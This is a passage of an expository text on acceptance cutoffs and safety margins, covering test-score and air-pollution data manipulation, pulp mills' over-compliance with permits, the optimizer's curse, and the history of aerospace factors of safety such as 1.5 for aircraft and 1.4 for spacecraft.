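Someone can also push a result over a cutoff by changing the measurement, even if the thing being measured stays the same. High-school students in New York State take the Regents exams, which are scored from 0 to 100. During the 2000s, a student needed at least 65 in five core subjects for a Regents diploma, and many could get a lower diploma with 55. Teachers at the student's own school graded the exams.

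In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied 1.63 million of these exams from 2004 to 2010. Scores spiked clearly at 55 and 65, with too few just below. Students could hardly have aimed for exactly 65, because only the graders had the charts for converting raw points into final scores. The number of scores missing below the cutoffs was close to the number of extra scores at or just above them. Averaging the two, Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers lifted about 6 percent of all scores from below a cutoff to the cutoff or higher, including 44 percent of those that would otherwise have fallen just short.

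Until 2011, schools had to grade math and science exams a second time if the score was between 60 and 64, which gave teachers a chance to raise it. When the state told schools to stop re-scoring exams just below the cutoffs, manipulation fell by about 80 percent. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools took over the grading. Students' knowledge is unlikely to have changed so abruptly, so the spikes must have come from the grading.

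Dee and colleagues found little sign that teachers did this to improve their school's ratings or their own pay. They think many wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. Having a score raised increased a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but reduced the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points. Dee and colleagues suggest that some students moved on without learning the introductory material.

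Repeated testing can produce a similar spike without dishonesty, because students who fail try again and those who pass can stop. To avoid this, Dee and colleagues counted only each student's first attempt in a subject.

### Air-quality readings in Chinese cities

In the 2000s, the Chinese government judged city officials partly by how many "blue-sky days" their cities had, meaning days when an air pollution index was at or below 100. A city with automatic monitors got full marks for air quality if more than 85 percent of the days in a year qualified. The cities reported their own readings.

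A city could get more blue-sky days by closing factories for a while or requiring cleaner fuel, or it could report lower numbers. Either would put more readings just below the cutoff. In *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) tell the two apart by the shape of the distribution. If officials reduce pollution, aiming for a level just below the cutoff, the weather will still scatter the actual readings on both sides of it, and the distribution will have a smooth hump. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests that someone changed or discarded readings after seeing them.

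Ghanem and Zhang tested daily readings of PM10, particles of up to 10 micrometres, from 2001 to 2010 and found such a drop in 61 cities, 55 percent of their sample. Chance alone would produce a positive result in about 5 percent of cities. PM10 caused most failed days. The pair found no similar evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely determined whether a day passed, so officials had little reason to alter those readings.

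Earlier, *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* had reported a jump in the published index for 37 large cities. Ghanem and Zhang used the underlying concentrations instead, because the formula that converts concentrations into the index can create jumps even when no one has altered the readings. Their test would miss a city that subtracted the same amount from every reading, and it measures how confident one can be that there is a drop, not how many days a city altered. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) later estimated that manipulation accounted for between 4 and 16.8 percent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days, depending on the year.

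China later switched to automatic monitoring. In a study described by the American Economic Association, Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu compared reported levels of PM10 particles before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. They used the increase to estimate how much cities had manipulated the earlier data.

For Japanese cars, the shape of the distribution can't show whether the recorded weights are real, because manufacturers control weight so precisely that real changes also produce a sudden jump. Ruling out false figures would require weighing the cars. The difference matters for safety because a product that was really changed meets the cutoff, but if someone changed only the measurement, the product still fails it, and any gap between the product and the true limit is smaller than the records suggest.

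### Factories that stay far below their limits

Water-pollution permits are the main evidence against the idea that choices pile up at cutoffs. In the United States, a permit limits how much of each pollutant a factory may discharge. Treating waste water costs money, which gives factories a reason to discharge as much as the permit allows.

Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, studied monthly reports from 251 large pulp and paper mills in 28 states, covering 1990 to 2004 except 1997. The reports measured suspended solids and biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen the waste uses as it decays. On average, the mills discharged about 30 percent of the solids and less than 40 percent of the oxygen demand that their permits allowed. In a typical month, only about 1 percent of mills broke a limit.

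The mills reported these figures themselves, so the low numbers could be false. But employees who deliberately misreport can go to prison, and Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference between the discharges reported with and without inspectors present.

Part of the explanation is that a mill can't control its discharge exactly. Many mills break down their waste with microorganisms, whose performance depends on temperature, acidity, light and the mix of nutrients. Many of the treatment basins are outdoors, so the weather affects them. About half of the violations for oxygen demand came from mills whose median discharge was below half of the limit, so a mill that is usually far below its limit can still exceed it in some months.

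### Why random output makes a maximizer keep a gap

For example, suppose a mill chooses a target for its average discharge, as a percentage of the permitted amount. Each month's actual discharge varies around the target according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The mill saves $100 a month in treatment costs for every point by which it raises the target, and each month in violation costs it $30,000 in fines and other trouble. (These figures are invented.)

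If the mill set its target at 100, it would break the limit in half of all months, at an average cost of $15,000 a month. A lower target means more treatment but fewer violations. The best target is about 78, where raising it by one point would add as much to the expected cost of violations as it saves in treatment. That one-point increase would save $100 and raise the chance of a violation by about a third of a percentage point, which costs an average of $100.

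| Standard deviation | Cost of a violation | Best target | Chance of a violation each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30,000 | 100 | 0% |
| 5 | $30,000 | 87 | 0.6% |
| 10 | $30,000 | 78 | 1.3% |
| 20 | $30,000 | 62 | 2.9% |
| 10 | $15,000 | 81 | 2.9% |
| 10 | $60,000 | 75 | 0.6% |

(The table assumes that the mill can't discharge more than about two and a quarter times its limit. Otherwise it might save money by ignoring the limit and paying every month.)

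The owner cares only about money and still keeps a gap of 22 points. This is consistent with the exchange argument, because raising the target further doesn't improve the result once the owner counts the expected cost of violations. The gap would disappear if the discharge didn't vary. It would also disappear if violations cost nothing, because the mill would then have no reason to observe the limit.

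The limit still matters to a mill with this much slack. If the regulator lowers the limit by one point, the best target also falls by one point and the mill loses $100 a month. The limit therefore has a positive shadow price even though the average discharge is well below it. According to a research report published by the US Environmental Protection Agency, Brannlund and Lofgren found this pattern in Sweden, where pollution limits constrained pulp and paper mills even though their average discharges were below the limits.

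### Evidence on variability and punishment

The example predicts that plants with more variable discharges will aim lower. In *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?*, Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz (2006) used monthly data on plants across the United States from 1991 to 1999 and found that plants whose discharges varied more had lower median discharges. They call this strong evidence for a "safety margin" effect.

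The gap should also grow when plants expect harsher punishment. Shimshack and Ward found that when a state fined one mill, other mills in the state reduced their discharges, including many that were already well below their limits. The effect was larger for mills whose variable discharges put them at greater risk of a violation.

Weaker monitoring seems to have the opposite effect. In *Effects of Water Quality Monitoring on Plant-Level Pollution*, Chakraborti studied 264 large municipal plants in three states, including some in places where regulators had cut water quality monitoring by 70 percent. The plants in those places increased their discharges of oxygen-demanding waste by 18 to 39 percent relative to the others. Some of the gap below the limit therefore depended on plants believing they were monitored.

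Variability and fines probably don't explain the whole gap. Shimshack and Ward counted only 39 fines in 14 years, averaging about $32,700. Their figures imply roughly 600 months in which some mill broke a limit, so there was about one fine for every 15 such months, or only about $2,100 per violation. However, mills may also fear much more severe penalties that regulators rarely need to use. Bandyopadhyay and Horowitz conclude that plants discharge less than the rules allow even after accounting for variability. They also found that plants in richer communities were less likely to violate their permits, so pressure from neighbours may play a part. Other economists point to customers who prefer cleaner producers, and to treatment equipment that comes only in large sizes.

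Another reason is that one treatment process often removes several pollutants. A mill that must limit its oxygen demand will also remove solids, and may end up far below the solids limit without trying to. Shimshack and Ward found that mills' response to enforcement on one pollutant depended partly on their risk of violating the limit on the other. Some of the slack in the permit data is therefore a by-product of a different limit, as it was for the steel rod that was not allowed to stretch too far.

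## What errors do to an option that only just passes

The paper mills kept a gap because they knew that their discharges varied from month to month. The designer of the steel rod has so far treated load and strength as exact numbers. The lightest rod that passes has an area of 400 mm² and no slack, so it would not pass if the load were any higher or the strength any lower than the designer assumed.

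### Random variation in load and strength

Suppose the heaviest load in the rod's lifetime averages 100 kN, with a standard deviation of 10 kN. The steel's strength averages 250 N/mm² with a standard deviation of 8 percent, so a 400 mm² rod can carry 100 kN on average, with a standard deviation of 8 kN. If load and strength vary independently, the difference between what the rod can carry and the load has a standard deviation of √(10² + 8²), or 12.8 kN. This difference averages zero, so the reliability index is also zero, and the rod has a 50 percent chance of failing.

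This result requires only that the average strength equal the average load, and that the difference between strength and load be as likely to fall below its average as above it, as in the normal distribution or any other symmetric one. The size of the variation doesn't change the failure rate. If a designer buys more uniform steel and controls the load to within a kilonewton, the rod still fails half the time, although by a smaller amount.

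The probability can differ from one half if either assumption is wrong. If most loads are slightly below average and a few are far above it, the load exceeds its average less than half the time. The figure of 250 N/mm² might also be cautious. If 95 percent of bars are stronger than that, the average strength is about 288 N/mm², and the rod fails about 13 percent of the time. But in that case, whoever chose the figure has already given the designer a safety margin.

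Engineers find the same result in much larger problems. *Industrial Application of a Multi-Disciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties* (2026) optimizes a pair of telecommunication satellites and then simulates the uncertainties. The best design exactly met its limits on the time needed to raise the orbit and on propellant for the electric thrusters. In the simulation, it broke these limits with probabilities of 50.45 and 50.30 percent, even though time and propellant varied by only 1.3 and 1.4 percent.

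The size of the variation determines how badly an option fails. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski examine a standard test problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. The best solution exactly meets a constraint that requires a certain sum to be at least 23.4. When they changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.1 percent, the solution broke this constraint half the time. In 18 percent of cases, it fell short by more than 150 percent of the required value. Such small errors have such a large effect because the 23.4 is the difference between two totals of about 105,000 each, and 0.1 percent of 105,000 is 105.

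This problem is an extreme case. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski studied 90 problems from the same collection in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (2000). According to the later book, errors of 0.01 percent led to violations of more than 50 percent in 13 of the 90.

The 24 mm rod that the shop happened to stock has an area of 452 mm² and fails about 17 percent of the time, while the 400 mm² rod, which has no slack, fails half the time. Halving both standard deviations would reduce the larger rod's failure rate to about 3 percent but leave the smaller rod's unchanged. More consistent manufacturing therefore makes failure less likely only if the rod has some slack to begin with.

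### Choosing on the basis of uncertain tests

Random variation affects a rod after the designer has chosen it, but errors in measurement affect which rod the designer chooses. Suppose a supplier offers 20 rods that can each carry only 95 kN, when the cutoff is 100. The designer doesn't know this and tests each rod once, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 kN. Each rod is one standard deviation below the cutoff, so it has a 16 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is

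1 − 0.841²⁰ = 0.97.

If the rods can carry only 90 kN, two standard deviations below the cutoff, each has a 2.3 percent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 37 percent with 20 rods and 90 percent with 100. A designer who tests many rods and keeps whichever passes will therefore often accept one that is too weak, while an inspector who tests one rod chosen in advance would rarely do so.

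Having good rods in the pile gives only limited protection against choosing one that is too weak. The designer takes the lightest rod that passes, and a rod that passes by luck is usually lighter than one that is strong enough.

In the earlier example, the designer collected rods with areas spread evenly from 200 to 1,000 mm². If the test has the same error of 5 kN, equivalent to 20 mm² of steel, a randomly chosen candidate has about a 1 percent chance of being too thin and passing anyway. If at least one of the *n* candidates does so, the lightest rod that passes is too thin. The chance of this is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

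| Candidates | Chance that the chosen rod is too thin | Average true area of the chosen rod |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 470 mm² |
| 100 | 63% | 395 mm² |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 369 mm² |

When the tests were perfect, a longer search brought the designer closer to 400 mm², but when they are imperfect, the chosen rod can end up past 400 mm², and a longer search takes it further past. With a thousand candidates, the rod the designer chooses meets the cutoff in its test but is almost certainly unsafe.

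### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the general form of this effect. Even if each option's estimated value is right on average, the option with the highest estimate will on average be worth less than its estimate, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. When all the options have equal value, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, and 1.87 with 20.

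The error is smaller when the options differ more, because luck is then less likely to determine the winner. But it shrinks more slowly than the original paper indicated. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports a mistake in their simulation. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22.

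*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes a closer match, because a cutoff doesn't select the option that looks safest. Marks finds that people systematically overvalue an uncertain option whenever they choose it because its estimate exceeds a threshold. In the example, the 95 kN rods that pass have an average test result of 102.6 kN, which is 7.6 kN too high. Simon's rule of taking the first option that is good enough therefore doesn't avoid the problem, although it avoids the extra harm from preferring the lightest option.

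Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting every estimate before choosing, using what the chooser knew beforehand. Suppose the designer knows from experience that this supplier's rods carry 90 kN on average, with a standard deviation of 5 kN. The test error has the same standard deviation, so the best estimate for each rod is halfway between 90 kN and its test result. A rod that tests at 102 kN probably carries about 96 kN, so the designer should reject it. If the designer is wrong about the supplier's rods, the adjusted estimates will be less accurate.

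Learning from experience is harder if the designer follows up only the options that passed. *Naive Calibration* (2022) describes an entrepreneur who learns only from the investment projects she accepted. These return less than she estimated, because she dropped the projects with low estimates and never learned how they would have turned out. She treats the difference as a fixed bias and raises her cutoff. This makes the apparent bias larger, so she raises the cutoff again. For safety decisions, this mistake is at least cautious, but it could rule out many good options.

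A simpler precaution is to test the winner again and ignore the first result. If the designer retests every 95 kN rod that passes and rejects those that fail the second time, the chance that at least one of the 20 is accepted falls from 97 to 40 percent. It remains that high because several rods are retested, and any of them could pass again by luck.

### Optimizing against a sample

A computer can repeat the same mistake on a far larger scale. Many problems limit the risk of failure, for example to 5 percent, but the true risk of each option is too hard to calculate. An analyst can instead generate random scenarios and look for the cheapest option that passes in enough of them. In *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints*, Luedtke and Ahmed (2007) tested how often the true risk of such an option is within the limit.

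In one problem, a computer chose from 1,000 items to cover up to 200 random needs as cheaply as possible. When the option it chose had to pass all of 100 scenarios, only one of ten attempts produced an option with a true risk of 5 percent or less. The average risk was 10.7 percent and the highest was 18.5 percent. An option with a 10.7 percent risk, chosen in advance, would pass 100 scenarios in a row only about once in 80,000 tries. But the computer compared an enormous number of combinations, so it could find ones that happened to fit those 100 scenarios.

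Larger samples helped. When up to 5 percent of scenarios could fail, two of ten options met the limit with 1,000 scenarios, and eight did with 10,000. In a second problem, with 40 suppliers and 50 customers, Luedtke and Ahmed found that allowing 5 percent of scenarios to fail did not produce acceptable options even with large samples. When demand varied little, allowing only 3 percent of 10,000 scenarios to fail made all ten options acceptable. The computer still chose options right at the limit it was given, but that limit was now strict enough that the options also met the real one.

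They also checked each shipping plan against 250,000 new scenarios. This is like retesting the rod, and it works because the computer hadn't used those scenarios to choose the plan.

### Errors that more testing does not remove

Some errors shrink as data accumulates. *Cutting the Double Loop* (2018) examines designers who estimate a material's properties from a sample and use the estimates as if they were exact. At realistic sample sizes, too many of their designs are less reliable than intended, but with unlimited data the designs would be exactly as reliable as intended. The errors shrink because those in opposite directions cancel out. Averaging four tests halves the standard deviation of the error, and averaging 100 reduces it to a tenth.

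Averaging doesn't cancel errors that all point the same way. Suppose the testing machine reads 10 N/mm² too high, which raises the average of the test results by the same amount. Single bars vary by 20 N/mm², and the designer sets the permitted stress equal to the average result. The permitted stress then exceeds the steel's true average strength 69 percent of the time with one test and 84 percent of the time with four. With 100 tests it is too high almost every time, even though the designer is more confident in it.

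Errors in a model behave in the same way. The designer assumes the weight hangs straight down and the stress is equal everywhere in the rod. If the rod has a bolt hole near one end, the stress next to the hole is higher, and repeating the calculation gives the same wrong answer. Reliability calculations usually leave these errors out. For example, *Homotopy methods for constraint relaxation in unilevel reliability based design optimization* (Agarwal, Gano and colleagues) treats variation in loads and materials as random but assumes that errors in the model are minimal. A failure probability calculated this way is conditional on the model being right.

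Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that it always makes sense to assign model errors a probability distribution as well. The true data for a particular problem are fixed, even though nobody knows them exactly. Someone who understands the measuring process may be able to say that the true value lies within a certain interval, but not how likely each value in the interval is. A designer may instead treat a probability as a degree of belief about a fixed quantity, but still has to get the probabilities from somewhere, and the test results don't supply them.

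The most serious omission is a hazard that no constraint covers. Suppose workers later push up on the rod from below while they fit the weight. A slender rod can buckle under compression, and the force needed to buckle a round rod is proportional to the square of its area. Shaving the rod from 500 to 400 mm² reduces the load it can carry in tension by 20 percent, but reduces its resistance to buckling by 36 percent. The designer sees only the saving in mass. The thicker rod would have given some protection against buckling even if nobody had thought of it, but slack in the rod doesn't protect against every hazard, such as the hook it hangs from breaking.

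Even a correct calculation can become wrong with time. If corrosion removes 0.05 mm a year from the surface, the 400 mm² rod has an area of only 365 mm² after ten years. If its heaviest load comes then, its chance of failing is 76 percent instead of 50, given the variation in load and strength assumed earlier. For a rod that starts at 500 mm², the chance rises from 4 to 13 percent. The original test results don't reflect this change, because they are for new steel.

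### Several cutoffs at once

The best plan for the chemical plant exactly met its limits on both heat and fumes. If the plan has a one-half chance of breaking each limit and the errors are independent, it meets both limits a quarter of the time. With *k* such limits, the chance of breaking at least one is 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, or about 97 percent for five limits.

Errors in different limits often have the same cause. A thermometer that reads too low affects every temperature limit in the plant, and if a bridge's designer overestimated the strength of the steel, every beam is weaker than planned. When the same error affects all the limits equally, they either all hold or all fail, and the chance of a violation stays at one half.

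In many real cases, the error on each limit is partly shared with the other limits and partly separate. Suppose the error is the sum of these two parts, which follow the same symmetric distribution. With ten limits, the plan meets all of them only if the shared part helps by more than the worst of the ten separate parts hurts. These eleven quantities are independent and equally likely to be the largest, so the plan meets all ten limits one time in eleven. With *k* limits, the chance of at least one violation is *k* / (*k* + 1).

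| Limits met exactly | Independent errors | Half-shared errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 83% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

Errors in opposite directions are worse than independent ones. If a plant divides a fixed flow of cooling water between two machines so that each gets exactly the minimum it needs, any error in the division leaves one machine short.

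A designer who wants all the limits to hold at once must leave more slack on each than if each limit were checked separately. In Luedtke and Ahmed's shipping problem, for example, all 50 customers must receive enough at once at least 95 percent of the time. If demands were independent and every customer faced the same risk, each could run short only about 0.1 percent of the time.

Shared errors lower the chance that at least one limit fails but raise the chance that they all fail together. With ten limits, all ten fail together about 0.1 percent of the time if the errors are independent, and 9 percent of the time if they are half shared. Joint failure matters most when some of the limits apply to backups meant to work when something else has failed.

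## Factors of safety in structural design

The 400 mm² rod fails half the time because the average load it can carry is no higher than the load the designer expects. Structural engineers have long dealt with this by multiplying the expected load by a factor of safety before they check the design. Wilbur Wright wrote to his father in 1900 that he was building his flying machine to hold about five times his own weight and testing every piece, according to *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history written for the US Air Force. Engineers were already using such factors for structures on the ground. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, traces the term "factor of safety" to a manual of 1858 and notes that a German railway engineer recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension in the 1860s.

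### From limit load to margin of safety

Aerospace engineers follow three steps:

1. They set the *limit load*, the highest load they expect the structure to meet in service.
2. They multiply the limit load by the factor of safety. The result is the *ultimate load*.
3. They work out the *allowable load*, the highest load the structure can take without failing, and check that it is at least as high as the ultimate load.

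The margin of safety expresses the result of the check as a fraction:

margin of safety = allowable load / (factor of safety × limit load) − 1

A structure with a margin of safety of 0.2 is 20 percent stronger than the rule requires, and one with a negative margin does not meet the rule. The ultimate load is therefore the acceptance cutoff, and the margin of safety is the slack as a fraction of that cutoff.

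Engineers can correct a negative margin by strengthening the structure or by lowering the limit load. When a negative margin turned up in the vertical tail of the Space Shuttle Columbia in 1999, NASA changed the Shuttle's path to orbit so that the tail would not reach the critical load. *White Paper on Factors of Safety* (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012) reports that NASA removed this restriction on the path after flight data gave a better estimate of the loads.

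The same words have other meanings outside aerospace. Raju and colleagues point out that many engineering textbooks define the factor of safety as the allowable load divided by the limit load, and the margin as that factor minus one. A structure that can carry exactly 1.5 times its limit load has a margin of 0.5 by the textbook definition, but zero in an aerospace report that requires a factor of 1.5. Hansson writes that some engineers use "safety margin" only for an added distance, such as the minimum separation between aircraft, and "safety factor" for a multiplier.

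### A factor of 1.5 for the rod

With a limit load of 100 kN and a factor of 1.5, the rod must be able to carry 150 kN. At 250 N/mm², this requires a steel cross-section of 600 mm².

| Area | Load it can carry | Margin of safety | Mass per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mm² | 125 kN | −0.17 | 3.93 kg |
| 600 mm² | 150 kN | 0 | 4.71 kg |
| 800 mm² | 200 kN | 0.33 | 6.28 kg |

A designer who wants the lightest rod that passes will still stop exactly at the new requirement, 600 mm², with a margin of safety of zero. But this rod can carry 50 kN more than the expected load. With the variation in load and strength assumed earlier, the chance of failure drops from one half to less than one in a thousand. The rod is also 50 percent heavier than one designed without the factor.

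An aircraft engineer would size the rod a little differently, because aerospace rules usually require two checks. The structure must not break at the ultimate load, and it must not deform permanently in a harmful way at the limit load. Suppose the steel starts to stretch permanently at 250 N/mm² but doesn't break until 400 N/mm². The rod needs a cross-section of 375 mm² to survive the ultimate load of 150 kN without breaking, and 400 mm² to carry the limit load of 100 kN without stretching permanently. The lightest rod that passes both checks is therefore 400 mm², the same as the rod with no factor. It won't break until the load reaches 160 kN, but anything much above 100 kN may leave it permanently longer.

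So the factor of 1.5 can protect against breaking while leaving no gap before permanent damage. Aircraft rules have accepted this since the 1930s. If an aircraft experiences loads beyond the limit and someone suspects harmful deformation, mechanics must inspect and repair it before it flies again.

### How aircraft came to have a factor of 1.5

*The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, is the best short account of the aircraft factor. For the early years, it relies on Muller and Schmid, who drew on the recollections of two people who helped write the rules.

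In the early 1920s, the US Army designed its aircraft to break at no less than a stated *load factor*, a multiple of the aircraft's weight. The factor of safety was nominally 2.0, which people often took to be the ratio of the ultimate load to the highest likely load. But nobody stopped pilots from exceeding half of the ultimate load. In a 1924 test flight, James Doolittle pulled out of a dive sharply enough to reach a load factor of 7.8 in an aircraft designed for 8.5, which is 1.09 times the load he reached. The Army then raised the design load factor for fighters to 12, and by 1930 a fighter designed to the new figure had reached 9.

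Flight tests couldn't settle what the factor of safety was, because the answer depended on what the engineers assumed. In 1930, tests on one fighter measured tail loads of about two thirds of the design loads. One report assumed that the factor should be 2.0, which limits flight loads to half the design load, and concluded that the design loads were too low. A second report used the same measurements but assumed a factor of 1.5, which puts the highest flight load at two thirds of the design load, about what the tests had found.

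The second view won. The US Army Air Corps first required a factor of 1.5 in 1930, for tail loads only, and made it a general requirement in March 1934. Civil rules, which had implied a factor of 2.0, changed in the same period. A lower factor seemed reasonable to the engineers because aircraft regularly flew at two thirds or more of their ultimate load without damage. It also suited the pilots, because a fighter that can withstand 12 times its weight is limited to manoeuvres of 6 times its weight under a factor of 2.0, but 8 times under a factor of 1.5. F. R. Shanley of the civil aviation authority, one of the engineers involved, favoured 1.5 mainly because it kept the permitted loads high.

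Performance also affected where the engineers set the limit. Covering the highest load factor recorded in flight would have required an ultimate load factor of 15.75, which they decided would make the aircraft too heavy. They chose a lower limit and relied on pilots to stay within it. A limit load therefore rests partly on an assumption about how people will operate the aircraft, and the factor of safety protects only as far as that assumption is realistic.

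The 1.5 factor is still in force. *Factor of safety*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires it for external loads on large airliners unless another rule specifies otherwise. Its wording dates from 1970. The eCFR, the online edition of the US regulations, lists the same factor for large helicopters.

### Why nobody can derive the number

One popular explanation is that the factor of 1.5 comes from the properties of aluminium. If a metal breaks at 1.5 times the stress at which it starts to deform permanently, a part that only just avoids permanent deformation at the limit load will only just avoid breaking at 1.5 times that load. The two checks then require the same amount of metal. Raju and colleagues give this explanation and name 17ST, an alloy common in the early 1930s.

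The strength ratios of aircraft materials don't explain the factor of 1.5. Muller and Schmid note that 17ST broke at 55,000 pounds per square inch and began to deform at 32,000, a ratio of 1.7. The other materials that Zipay and colleagues list in aircraft of the time, including spruce and several steels, had ratios from 1.25 to 1.85. A newer alloy, 24ST, had a ratio of about 1.5, which made the factor convenient. But the alloy wasn't the reason for the factor, which the Air Corps had already used for tail loads before it adopted 24ST.

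A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps' structural specification in 1936, later called the 1.5 factor an opinion about what was typical of flight operations. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, add that nobody at the time could have justified it statistically. The evidence for it was mostly that aircraft built to roughly that standard were flying safely. This evidence is weaker than a derivation, but decades of further flying have added to it. It applies only to aircraft built, inspected and flown in similar ways.

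### The lower factor for spacecraft

Spacecraft commonly use a factor of 1.4, which Zipay and colleagues trace to a study for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned military spaceplane. To save weight on its booster, engineers lowered the factor against breaking to 1.4. Because they were unsure how large pressurized tanks would behave under flight loads and heat, they combined it with a factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. They intended this pair of factors only for that booster. NASA programmes later accepted 1.4 with a factor of 1.0 against permanent deformation, which kept the weight saving but omitted the margin the engineers had added for their uncertainty about the tanks.

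NASA also updated the Shuttle's steering software on the day of launch to control the loads during ascent, restricted how the vehicle could fly on re-entry, and used flight measurements to correct its structural models. These precautions made loads beyond the limit less likely, which partly made up for having less strength in reserve.

Lowering the factor of safety saves less weight in a real airframe than in the rod, presumably because requirements other than strength determine the size of some of the airframe's parts. Based on aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, Zipay and colleagues estimate that structural weight varies with the factor raised to the power of 0.604. Reducing the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would then save about 4 percent of the weight, and reducing it to 1.25 would save about 10 percent. For the rod, whose mass is proportional to the factor, the same changes would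 save 7 and 17 percent.

Even so, spacecraft designers work hard to save weight. Zipay and colleagues put the cost of removing a pound from a finished design at $10,000 for Apollo and $50,000 for the Shuttle. When a manager asks for a lower factor of safety, they recommend first considering tighter manufacturing tolerances, stronger batches of material, or operating limits that remove the worst loads. They also advise against adding arbitrary "uncertainty factors" to the loads early on, because the added weight is hard to remove later.

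### Aircraft and spacecraft loaded beyond their limits

Loads sometimes exceed the limit, and a safety factor of 1.5 is not always enough. In 1963, a Boeing 720 broke up in a severe thunderstorm and crashed in the Florida Everglades. In 1966, a Boeing 707 broke up over Gotemba, Japan, after a gust in abnormally severe turbulence loaded it far beyond its design limit. A fault in the aircraft can also overload it. In 1991, a device for slowing a Boeing 767 after landing deployed in flight over Thailand, and the aircraft disintegrated, killing all 223 people on board.

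Other aircraft have survived. In 1979, a Boeing 727 over Michigan rolled into a spiral dive and lost about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds, going faster than its structure was certified for. The crew regained control at about 5,000 feet and landed the badly damaged aircraft. Eight of the 89 people on board had minor injuries. In 1985, a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific and fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. Those on board felt up to five times their normal weight before the captain levelled out.

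Spacecraft have also gone past their limits under much more controlled conditions:

- **Apollo 15** lost one of its parachutes and landed at 10 metres per second instead of 8.5, which raises the energy of the impact by 38 percent.
- **The first Space Shuttle flight** began with a pressure wave from the boosters that made the vehicle flex more than expected. Inspectors later found a buckled strut.
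- **The third Shuttle flight** slightly overloaded one spot on a wing because the wind changed direction between the last balloon measurement and the launch. Inspectors found no damage.
- **The International Space Station** shook excessively in 2009 when its thrusters fired abnormally.

Zipay and colleagues selected these cases to show what the factor is for, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often it saves an aircraft. The paper also doesn't compare the load on each structure with its ultimate load. Some of the survivors may have used only a little of the reserve, and others may have survived because their parts were stronger than the rules required. The cases do show that actual loads can exceed the limit load.

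### What the factor is meant to cover

Zipay and colleagues argue that many engineers expect the factor of safety to cover more than it is meant to. They say it is meant to cover three things: accidental loads above the limit load, bending or twisting above the limit load that could endanger the structure, and parts within tolerance but thinner than the analysis assumed.

The rod illustrates the last of these. A round rod of 600 mm² has a diameter of 27.6 mm. If the drawing allows it to be 0.3 mm thinner, an acceptable rod may carry only 147 kN. A large spacecraft has tens of thousands of parts, and analysing each at its thinnest would be far more work, so engineers let the factor cover small differences like this.

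The factor does not cover mistakes in the structural analysis, poor design, variation in the strength of materials, or manufacturing errors such as misdrilled holes and missing parts. Each of these has its own safeguard. For example, engineers use a deliberately low value for a material's strength, based on test statistics, and inspectors are supposed to catch misdrilled holes. Zipay and colleagues consider it luck if the factor happens to prevent a failure from one of these causes.

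Other experts disagree, including some at NASA. In a white paper, Raju and colleagues write that the factor accounts for variation in materials and the limits of the methods of analysis, but not for uncertainty about external loads. This is nearly the reverse of the first list. Modlin and Zipay say that the white paper contains errors and misinterpretations. Hansson gives a broader list than either. He writes that, according to standard accounts of structural mechanics, safety factors compensate for five sources of failure: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, imperfect theories of how things fail, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error.

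Hansson argues that the last three are an important reason to use a safety factor. An engineer can measure how much loads vary, but can't easily adjust a calculation for the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) list safety reserves as one of four broad groups of safety practices. They argue that these practices make more sense when we distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that safety factors are indispensable against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate.

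Part of this disagreement is between what a factor does and what a designer may rely on it to do. The additional steel in the rod resists failure whatever the cause. Suppose three things can go wrong:

- The load is 20 percent above the limit, at 120 kN.
- The steel is 10 percent weaker than specified.
- A bolt hole that the analysis left out reduces the strength by 15 percent.

The 600 mm² rod survives any two of these. If the steel is weak and the load is high, for example, it can carry 135 kN and has to carry 120 kN. But if all three happen together, it can carry only 115 kN and fails. Hansson is right that the reserve helps against a forgotten bolt hole, but it may be too small if the analyst, the steel supplier and the pilot each assume that all of it is available for their own errors. The narrow list of Zipay and colleagues guards against this by keeping most of the reserve for loads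 and requiring everyone else to control their errors in other ways.

### Current factors for spaceflight hardware

The minimum factors of safety that NASA requires today suggest that a factor's size depends on more than the loads. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) lists these minimums and generally makes no distinction between crewed and robotic missions.

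| Structure | How engineers verify it | Factor against breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Metal | Strength test | 1.4 |
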